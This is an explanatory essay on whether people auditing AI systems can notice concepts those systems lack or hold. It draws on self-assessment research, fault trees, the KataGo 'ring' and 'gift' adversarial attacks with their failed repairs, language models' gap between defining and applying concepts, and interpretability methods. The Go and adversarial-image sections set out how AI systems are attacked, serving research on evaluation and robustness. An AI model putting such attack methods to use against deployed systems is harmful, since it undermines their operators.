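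In Kruger and Dunning's tests of humour, grammar and logic, participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Patton and Dunning describe a similar result from about 1,100 medical trainees on an obstetrics rotation. The weakest trainees got Ds and Fs on the final exam but thought they had earned a B or B minus, while the strongest slightly underestimated themselves.

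Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that this pattern could arise even if weak performers had no less insight than anyone else. People tend to rate themselves above average on almost everything, including their driving and their leadership, as Dunning wrote in The Psychologist. Estimates are also only loosely correlated with scores, and when two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other (regression to the mean).

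These two facts alone can produce a pattern much like Kruger and Dunning's result. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. Yet in this example neither the weak nor the strong performers have any insight into how well they did.

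The original researchers replied that such effects account for only part of the gap. A test score includes luck, so some people in the bottom quarter are better than their score suggests. Ehrlinger (2008), working with Dunning, Kruger and others, applied a standard correction for this and found that the overestimates became only slightly smaller. Offering people money for accurate estimates did not remove them either. But correcting for luck does not show whether people simply start from a flattering guess.

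Later studies have reached conflicting conclusions. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared measured and self-estimated intelligence in 929 people and found almost no sign that people with lower scores judged their own intelligence less accurately. A year later Rachel Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies with much larger samples and concluded that weak performers were less able to tell whether their individual answers were right.

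The two sides disagree about whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones, but neither claims that confidence is a reliable guide to ability. For an audit, this common ground matters more than the dispute. If Krueger and Mueller are right, an auditor's confidence may be uninformative no matter how skilled the auditor is.

### What reveals a missing idea

Showing students what they had missed worked for Caputo and Dunning, but someone had to tell the students that the items were correct. Without that help, people may learn nothing from seeing better answers. In one of their grammar studies, Kruger and Dunning showed participants tests that other people had completed. The best performers realized they had underrated themselves relative to others and raised their estimates, but the worst did not lower theirs. In another study, participants who had done badly on a logic test rated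 their earlier performance more realistically after a short course taught them to solve the problems.

Learning the name of a concept is much less useful, and can create false confidence. Patton and Dunning describe an experiment in which students finishing a course on psychology and law answered questions about made-up legal concepts. About 83% claimed to know at least something about these concepts, far more than in a comparison class.

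Contact with people who have an idea can reveal gaps that more data would not. In 1980 the psychologist Geert Hofstede published a study of values among IBM employees in more than 50 countries and identified four dimensions on which national cultures differ. His questions came from Western researchers. Michael Harris Bond then asked Chinese colleagues to list basic values, surveyed students in 23 countries, and found another dimension, which contrasts persistence and thrift with tradition and personal stability. Wu and Dunning report that this dimension later predicted countries' economic growth. Surveying another 50 countries with the original questions would probably not have revealed it. Even brief contact can reveal a gap. In *Invisibility of Social Privilege to Those Who Have It*, both men and women became more aware of gender discrimination after watching a transgender woman describe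 her experience of living as a woman.

When nobody else has the idea, people have to rely on their own failed predictions to notice that they lack it, but they can explain those failures away, which weakens the signal. Chess players have a rating based on the results of their games, but according to a study Patton and Dunning cite, they believe on average that it understates their ability by as much as 180 points. Under the usual formula, a player who really was 180 points stronger would expect to take about 74% of the points from an opponent at the lower rating. Players keep believing they are underrated even though they repeatedly do worse than that.

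A wrong idea may also predict well enough that it rarely fails. Around 1840, many physicians believed that cholera and plague came from miasmas, poisonous vapours recognisable by their smell. They had no concept of germs, but their theory implied that filth should be cleaned up, which was largely the right thing to do. Wu and Dunning cite an interview study which found that 37% of students who were unaware of the biological concept behind a question still reached the correct answer through their own reasoning rather than blind guessing.

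To expose a theory like that, someone has to find cases where it and the true theory make different predictions. When cholera broke out in London's Soho in 1854, the physician John Snow found that cases were concentrated among people who drank from one street pump. A nearby workhouse with its own well had few deaths, although its inmates breathed much the same air as their neighbours.

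## Can people tell when a system they are evaluating lacks a concept?

Auditors also have to find concepts that people have and the system lacks (H minus M in Kim's diagram). Research on how people evaluate incomplete systems suggests that they often don't think to check for these. Checking should be easier than looking for concepts that people lack, because an auditor who knows what an ignition fault is can check whether a diagnostic system allows for one.

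### A diagram with missing branches

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a diagram leaves out things they know about. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with general causes on the main branches and specific ones beneath them. The full tree for "a car fails to start" had main branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, plus a seventh branch for "all other problems".

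The researchers asked college students to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned every group that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that they attributed only 14.0%. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches attributed 22.7% instead of 61.1%. Most of the missing share went to the branches that the students could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from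 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting and ignition systems were missing. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought that cars failed to start less often.

These students could have used everyday knowledge to list some of the missing causes, whereas Caputo and Dunning's students had no way to count the words they had missed.

The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The mechanics put 21.5% of failures under "all other problems" instead of the correct 44.1%. This is a large error, but the mechanics did better than that conclusion suggests. Their estimates put about 41% of the missing branches' probability under "all other problems", compared with 16% for students given the same tree. The two groups of mechanics had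 only 13 and 16 people, so chance may explain some of their advantage over the students.

Later researchers accepted the result but disagreed about why it happens. One explanation, availability, is that people judge a cause to be likely if it comes to mind easily, and the diagram brings only some causes to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared this with two alternatives, ambiguity and credibility. If the categories are ambiguous, people may count a missing cause under a branch they can see, such as an ignition fault under the battery. If the diagram seems credible, they may assume that it includes everything important.

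*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, a 2005 paper by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, proposes another explanation: people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. With seven branches, each would start at 14.3%, and with four, at 25%. The students' estimates for "all other problems" in the full tree and the first incomplete tree, 7.8% and 14.0%, are both a little over half of these starting shares. The estimate in the other incomplete tree, 22.7%, fits the explanation less well because it is almost the whole starting share. In Fox and Clemen's experiments, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

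The explanations suggest different remedies. If people trust the diagram too much, an auditor should be wary of a tidy list of features supplied by a system's developer. If Fox and Clemen are right, even a sceptical auditor may give "everything else" too little weight because it is only one item on the list. Dividing that item into several categories should then raise the estimate.

Psychologists use the term omission neglect for the wider tendency to judge by the information at hand and allow too little for what is missing. Intelligence analysts rarely have all the evidence, and *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, applies the mechanics' result to their work. The most direct remedy is to name what is missing, since the students who saw all the branches gave them substantial weight. An auditor could do this with a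 checklist of concepts that a system ought to have, but the checklist can include only concepts its writer knows.

### Explaining how a system works

People also overestimate how well they understand the systems they evaluate. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step caused the next, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

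Participants rated their understanding lower after writing an explanation than before. General overconfidence can't fully explain this, because people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Experts also overestimate their understanding. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes that professional scientists' explanations may not be so different.

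Trying to explain a mechanism reduces the illusion of understanding it. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, write that adults recognise their mistake by giving explanations. People may otherwise confuse knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Asking people explicitly about the mechanism also lowers their ratings of their own understanding.

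An auditor could use the same exercise by writing out, step by step, how a system gets from an input to a decision. The steps where the explanation becomes vague are good places to test. But a vague step shows only that the auditor doesn't understand that part of the system, which may still work well.

Reading someone else's explanation can make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they already know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. Auditors who rely on machine-written descriptions of features may make the same mistakes.

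### The Go programs' blind spot

The best-documented case of an AI system with an unnoticed gap comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. KataGo played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players without search, and was much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

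In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started from random play and faced a fixed copy of KataGo, at first an early, weaker version. It could see what KataGo's network would do in any position, but not the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary against the patched program.

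The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A human player would have seen the danger and avoided it.

This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo without search. More search helped the unpatched version but did not solve the problem. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when each move could take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

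The adversary lost to human amateurs, but people could learn its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people used the attack successfully against several other leading Go programs. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against one of these, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. People's understanding of the weakness was apparently more general than the strategy the adversary had learned.

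KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Any of these players could see that a surrounded ring was in trouble, so they had the concept that KataGo seemed to lack, but they had no reason to test for it. The attack involves moves that lose to ordinary players, so someone trying to play well would have been unlikely to discover it by accident.

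### Repairs that did not generalise

KataGo may have had the concept of a ring but applied it badly. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. A few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, but the network's estimates of who would win were still badly wrong for closed rings.

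Attempts to repair KataGo give better evidence about what it had learned. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions, which had trained on more of these positions, including new ones that Go players had discovered online. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

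| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | Further retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
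| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The amount of search differs between rows, so the win rates are not all directly comparable. The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched a lot. But after the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary that beat the defended program in most games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program.

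The successful ring attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People see these differences as minor, and none of them makes the attack much harder to stop. A novice can learn one defence that covers them all. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on and then lost to slightly different ones, which suggests that it had learned individual cases but not what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily.

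They also tested whether the type of network caused this weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbouring areas and might therefore have trouble with a large ring. The researchers trained a professional-strength Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

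The "gift" attack, which involved no ring, led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to recapture, but the rules forbade it because the move would have repeated an earlier position. KataGo's network receives information about which moves are illegal for this reason, so the mistake is hard to explain as missing information. An evaluator who had checked whether KataGo received this information would have been falsely reassured.

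### Language models that define a concept but cannot apply it

Asking a language model to define a concept can be a misleading test of whether it has the concept, because it may give a correct definition and still fail to use the concept correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts, and the models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. It then tested whether the models could use the same concepts to classify, produce and edit examples. For instance, a model might explain correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then complete such a poem with a word that does not rhyme.

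The "potemkin rate" is the share of these further questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Because it excludes concepts the model could not define, it separates this problem from plain ignorance. The rates were high for every model and every subject area. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

A person who can define a concept can usually apply it in simple cases, so teachers need to ask only a few questions. The results suggest that evaluators can't assume this about a language model. They can check how well a short test predicts a model's later answers by asking more questions. In one analysis, the researchers credited a model with a concept only after it gave a correct definition and a certain number of correct classifications, then measured how it did on ten more questions.

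A model that fails to apply a concept may still have it. The model may have misread the question, or the question may be too hard for people as well. Repeated failure on simple and varied cases is stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept, as it was in Go.

### Testing with and without the concept

The researchers could find this gap between defining a concept and applying it because they understood the concepts themselves. They could write new cases and knew which answers were right. Similarly, a Go player who understands rings and suspects that a program misjudges them can set up a ring of any shape and see whether the program defends it.

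An evaluator who lacks the concept can't write such a test and has to wait for the system to fail, or search for failures automatically. Wang and colleagues' adversary didn't need information about rings, because the rules of Go determine who has won and so a failure can be identified without knowing its cause. Many tasks that people give AI systems have no such rules for judging the result. If only someone with the missing concept can see that an answer is wrong, an automated search can produce the wrong answer without anyone noticing.

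Even when a system clearly fails, someone has to work out what its failures have in common. Go experts could do this by reading the game records because they already knew how to judge a surrounded group. If the adversary had exploited a property of positions that no player recognised, the records would still have shown KataGo losing, but the experts might not have been able to explain why or predict which positions it would misjudge next.

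## Is there evidence that AI systems hold concepts people lack?

After watching KataGo lose, Go players could say what it was missing. In medicine and biology, researchers have found the reverse. A network answers a question about an image correctly, but specialists who study the same image cannot see what the answer is based on. The network must be using some distinction that the specialists do not draw, but they may still have every concept involved. The network could be measuring something familiar more finely than the eye can, or detecting an artifact of how a hospital takes its images. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to find the cue and, ideally, teach people to see it.

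### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell men from women using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, note that clinicians were unaware of any differences between men's and women's retinas in such photographs.

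In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) looked for the cue. Poplin's group had not released the network, and its heat maps highlighted only the fovea (the centre of sharp vision) and the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye). Eye specialists' guesses had ranged from the thickness of the tissue behind the retina to traces of mascara.

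Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which correctly identified sex from retinal photographs 82.9% of the time. One hypothesis was that it detected a patchwork in women's retinas, which arises because only one of the two X chromosomes is active in each cell. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so lack the patchwork, yet the network classified 33 of 36 of them as female. The researchers then moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had the largest effect, so they examined the blood vessels there and found that the angle between certain veins tends to be narrower in women.

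They tried to teach this cue through an online quiz. More than 200 people read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more. They averaged 54%, slightly better than guessing, and the best scored around 70%. Eye doctors did no better than anyone else. Dieck and colleagues suspected that the network also used features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

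A second attempt at teaching, in 2023, went better. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues confirmed five differences between male and female retinas and trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. The doctors performed at chance before the training, and their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations after it. This is a very large gain, but it does not measure how close they came to the network's performance.

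People can therefore learn at least part of the cue, and the part they have found is easy to put into words. The doctors already had the concept of an angle between two veins, but they did not know that this angle differs between the sexes.

The unexplained part is harder to judge. Some of it may be specific to particular collections of photographs, since Korot and colleagues' network correctly classified 86.5% of images from its original source and 78.6% of images from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUC of only 0.80 for a mixed group of eye patients. A more recent Japanese study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive.

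### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists commonly assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), also reports an AUC of 0.86 for networks originally trained to detect disease.

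The researchers tested several explanations for how the AI could identify a patient's race from the images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, but removing the bone-density information from the images made almost no difference to the AI's performance.

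Gichoya and colleagues also could not find where in the image the information was. In most cases, a network that saw one ninth of the X-ray did almost as well as one that saw all of it. Performance stayed high even after the broad shapes were filtered out and a person could no longer recognise any anatomy. Predictions were still somewhat better than chance when images were reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. They could not identify any feature of the images that explained the result, so they had nothing to teach radiologists.

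Later work has narrowed the question a little. Gichoya and colleagues had argued against equipment as the explanation, because the networks still recognized race in images from a single hospital or type of machine. But *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that how hospitals take the images plays a part. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the racial cues as spread throughout the image. They found that cropping chest X-rays to the lungs made diagnostic networks rely on those cues less, without making the diagnoses worse.

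People still understand this case the least, but it is not clear that they are missing a concept. The networks learned to predict a human category from labels that patients had supplied. People do not know how the networks get from the pixels to the label. If the networks add together thousands of faint correlations, there may be no single idea for anyone to grasp.

### Transmitters in a fly's brain

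Nerve cells signal to one another across junctions called synapses by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters. In larger animals, experts can tell from an electron micrograph whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. In flies and other invertebrates, experts cannot consistently identify the neurotransmitter from these images, so they need genetic or staining experiments, which can take weeks for each type of cell.

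In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) used the results of such experiments to label the synapses in images of a fly's brain, then trained a network to predict which of six transmitters each synapse releases. On neurons it had not seen in training, the network correctly classified 87% of individual synapses, and 94% of neurons when the predictions for each neuron's synapses were combined by vote. In images of a second fly's brain, the rates were 78% and 91%. The network did badly on serotonin, for which it had few examples. It did well on brain regions and cell lineages that the researchers had kept out of its training, so it was probably not identifying the transmitter from the synapse's location or the cell's ancestry.

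Ordinary heat maps did not help the researchers find the cue, because the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much. So they trained another network to redraw a synapse as if it used a different transmitter, without changing irrelevant details such as its orientation. They looked for the smallest area that changed the classifier's answer when swapped between the real and redrawn images. They compared these images and found at least one visible difference between each pair of transmitters.

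A redrawn image might contain differences that real synapses don't have, so annotators who did not know the network's answers outlined the structures in 222 real images. The measurements confirmed the differences among the three most common transmitters. For example, synapses that release glutamate have larger vesicles (the sacs that hold the transmitter) than those that release GABA. The annotators only outlined structures and did not have to learn to name transmitters. Some differences would be very hard to teach because they are smaller than a pixel, and Eckstein and colleagues say they would be nearly impossible to spot without paired images.

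Size and brightness are familiar concepts. If these differences account for most of the network's accuracy, which the measurements do not establish, then the network detects them better than biologists do but has no concept here that biologists lack.

### Human concepts in a chess network

The labels in these cases came from people, so a game may be a better place to look for concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead through possible moves. They took positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, and trained probes for these concepts at four of the network's 18 layers.

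In the early layers, the probes' accuracy reached about 85%. By layer 15 it was typically 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network starts with human-like concepts and shifts towards "alien representations" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

This evidence does not show that the network holds concepts people lack. Every probe tested for a human concept, so a low score shows at most that the concept has become hard to read, not what has replaced it. By layer 15, the network may have already used the information that a knight is well placed and stopped carrying it forward, or it may still carry that information in a form these probes don't detect.

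One of the study's comparisons shows how much the results depend on the probe. The simplest probe reads the activations at one of the 79 points in the network's input, the one used for estimating how good a move is. A more elaborate probe reads them at all 79 points, so it has all the information the simple probe has and could in principle match it by ignoring the other 78. It still scored much lower, for instance 62% against 80% for knight outposts (protected squares from which a knight is hard to drive away).

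Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are useless. They report that accuracy fell by 10–20%, although the published scores for their best method fell by only 4 to 11 percentage points. They attribute the fall to memorisation by the network. But the probes had also learned from standard positions, so they may themselves have failed to generalise to Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 avoid that mismatch, but they had just 240 positions to learn from, with 1,024 activation values at each point. The network itself plays Chess960 at closer to amateur strength, which is better evidence of memorisation.

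To show that the deep layers contain a new concept, someone would have to find a pattern there that sorts positions consistently, affects the choice of move and does not reduce to concepts players already have. Researchers have tried something like this with AlphaZero.

### Image features that look like noise

The most direct evidence of distinctions that people do not see comes from adversarial images, which are pictures with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the changes often exploit patterns that help to predict what is in a picture, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a defect in the classifier.

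Suppose that each picture x has a label y, which is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and that a feature f gives each picture a number. They call the feature useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point towards the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

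The main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. For example, the researchers changed a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a trained classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance, with about 63% accuracy across ten categories in one version. It could hardly have learned this from the features people see in the training pictures, because those were mostly paired with the wrong labels.

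These features meet much of the definition of a concept, because a network can reuse them on new pictures and uses them to predict. It is unclear whether they are a manageable number of distinctions or a vast collection of tiny regularities, like the suspected cues to race.

In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people images that machines had misclassified and asked them to guess the machine's label. People chose the machine's label more often than they would have by chance, even for some images that look like television static. People may therefore perceive some of what the machine responds to, even in a picture that looks like noise.

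But the participants chose from a list of labels, and recognising a suitable label is easier than thinking of one. Many of the images also contained visible patterns, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' changes were too faint to see. Both findings can be true, because people's judgements of what a strange pattern resembles partly match the machine's labels, but people cannot see some of the other patterns it uses.

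### Reasons to expect shared concepts

There are also general arguments that AI systems will mostly have concepts that people have. The simplest applies to language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. Someone who writes about a broken promise is using the concept of a promise, and a model with something like that concept will predict the next words better. Researchers have found signs of many human concepts in these models. Pierucci and colleagues list truth, refusal, sentiment, location and time among them. They also cite work by Engels and others in which models represented the days of the week in a circle and used it for calendar arithmetic.

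The list is less reassuring than its length suggests, because researchers usually started with a human concept and then looked for it. Text also contains regularities that its writers didn't intend and its readers don't notice, and training a model to predict text rewards it for learning those too. The argument is weakest for systems such as KataGo, which learned from its own games.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, is a broader argument that the world itself makes some concepts more useful than others. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on distant objects depends almost entirely on a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. Any system that needs to predict those effects would benefit from learning the same summaries. The weakness of the argument is that how useful a summary is depends on what a system can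 observe and has to predict. For example, doctors had no reason to learn how retinas differ by sex, because they could ask patients their sex.

If the world does favour certain concepts, separately trained models should come to resemble each other. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that models move towards one shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers give two models matching items, work out which items each model represents as similar, and compare the results.

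In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the strong form of this hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues report that when Gröger's team corrected the similarity measures for the size of the models, they found much weaker evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but near neighbours were still similar across models. For example, two models might both place a spaniel next to a beagle and a spoon next to a fork, but differ in how they arrange animals as a whole in relation to household objects. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

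An auditor relying on convergence therefore has more reason to expect agreement on close comparisons than on broad groupings.

Even if models converge on the same features, that alone would not show that people share them. One proposal is that features recurring across separately trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain, while features found in only one network may not. If that holds generally, an auditor could worry less about the shared features.

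Pierucci and colleagues point out, however, that two models can agree on a distinction for which people have no adequate description. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment partly illustrates this, because one network's non-robust features were enough to train another even though people could not see them. Agreement between models is evidence that a distinction reflects something in the data, but not that people draw the same distinction.

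### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, once drew a graph that combines the case for AI systems sharing human concepts with the case for their having strange ones. It plots how easily people can understand a model against how capable the model is. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", because they are too weak to express the right concept and rely on a jumble of rules of thumb instead. The concepts become crisp and familiar near human level, then increasingly alien as models surpass it.

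Olah has since written, in a comment on the discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that he made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition that may or may not be true. He based it on image classifiers. A model that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no intermediate layer, but very hard to understand if it has one. AlexNet, a much larger network for classifying photographs, has quite a few units that people can interpret, and its successor InceptionV1 seemed even easier to interpret. He describes these observations as neither rigorous nor systematic.

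He also offers other explanations for the same pattern. The small models may have overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of their training examples. Or they may rely more on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. If superposition causes the dip in the graph, the dip need not reflect confused concepts.

Language models do not seem to follow the left side of the curve. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected in the same discussion that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the opposite of what Olah saw in images. The post's author replied that today's large models might still be in the valley. That defence makes the curve hard to refute, because almost any difficulty in interpreting a large model would fit it. A later participant cited *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic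 Interpretability in Vision Models*, and the result in its title counts against the curve even for images.

Another participant suggested a way to keep part of the idea. As models get stronger, people might understand a smaller share of their abilities but a larger number of them.

The right side of the curve, where concepts become alien, matters most for auditing but has the least evidence. The chess study is not evidence for it because it compared layers within one network, whereas the curve compares networks of different strength. "Human level" is also not a single point. Pierucci and colleagues cite an argument by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that machine and human intelligence cannot be compared on a single scale, because a system can exceed people in some respects and differ from them in others. Board games avoid much of this difficulty because playing strength can be measured.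 Researchers could apply the same tests to a series of chess networks, from beginner to far above any human, and see whether human concepts first become easier to find and then harder.

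## What do interpretability methods do with a feature nobody can name?

Whether a network's concepts seem familiar or alien depends partly on how researchers look for them. The common methods all rely on human vocabulary at some stage. Some require researchers to name a concept before searching for it, so they can't be used to search for a feature that has no name. With others, researchers find features first and label them afterward, and the label may be wrong.

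### Methods that start with a human concept

Like probes, several other methods can look only for concepts that the auditor already has, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim helped to develop, asks the user for examples of a concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and run both through the network. They then train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which gives them a "stripes" direction. Finally, they measure whether moving a zebra picture's activations slightly in that direction raises the score for "zebra". The user never has to define stripes, so the method could work for a concept that people recognise but have no word for, like the mechanic's engine sound,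 as long as someone can pick out examples.

To extract "persona vectors" from a language model, researchers start with a plain-language description of a character trait. They create contrasting cases meant to bring out the trait, then find the direction in which the model's activations differ between them.

Network Dissection compares a unit in the network with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. If the unit responds to something not on the list, the result can only be a poor match or the name of a listed concept that happens to overlap with it.

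### Automatic labels and their scores

Sparse autoencoder features get their labels only after they are learned, and how many count as explained depends heavily on how strictly researchers test those labels.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Their inputs were 168,964 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model handles as single units) made up only of English letters. To label a feature, they gave another language model 30 tokens that activated the feature and 30 that did not, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The labelling model could also answer that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, they gave it only the rule and a new sample of tokens, and asked it to pick out the tokens that satisfied the rule.

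The labelling model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that passed the test on new tokens. To pass, a rule needed a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating tokens that the rule accepts and the share of other tokens that it rejects, so guessing would score about 0.5. If a catalogue printed every rule, about two thirds of the features that looked explained would have rules that failed the test.

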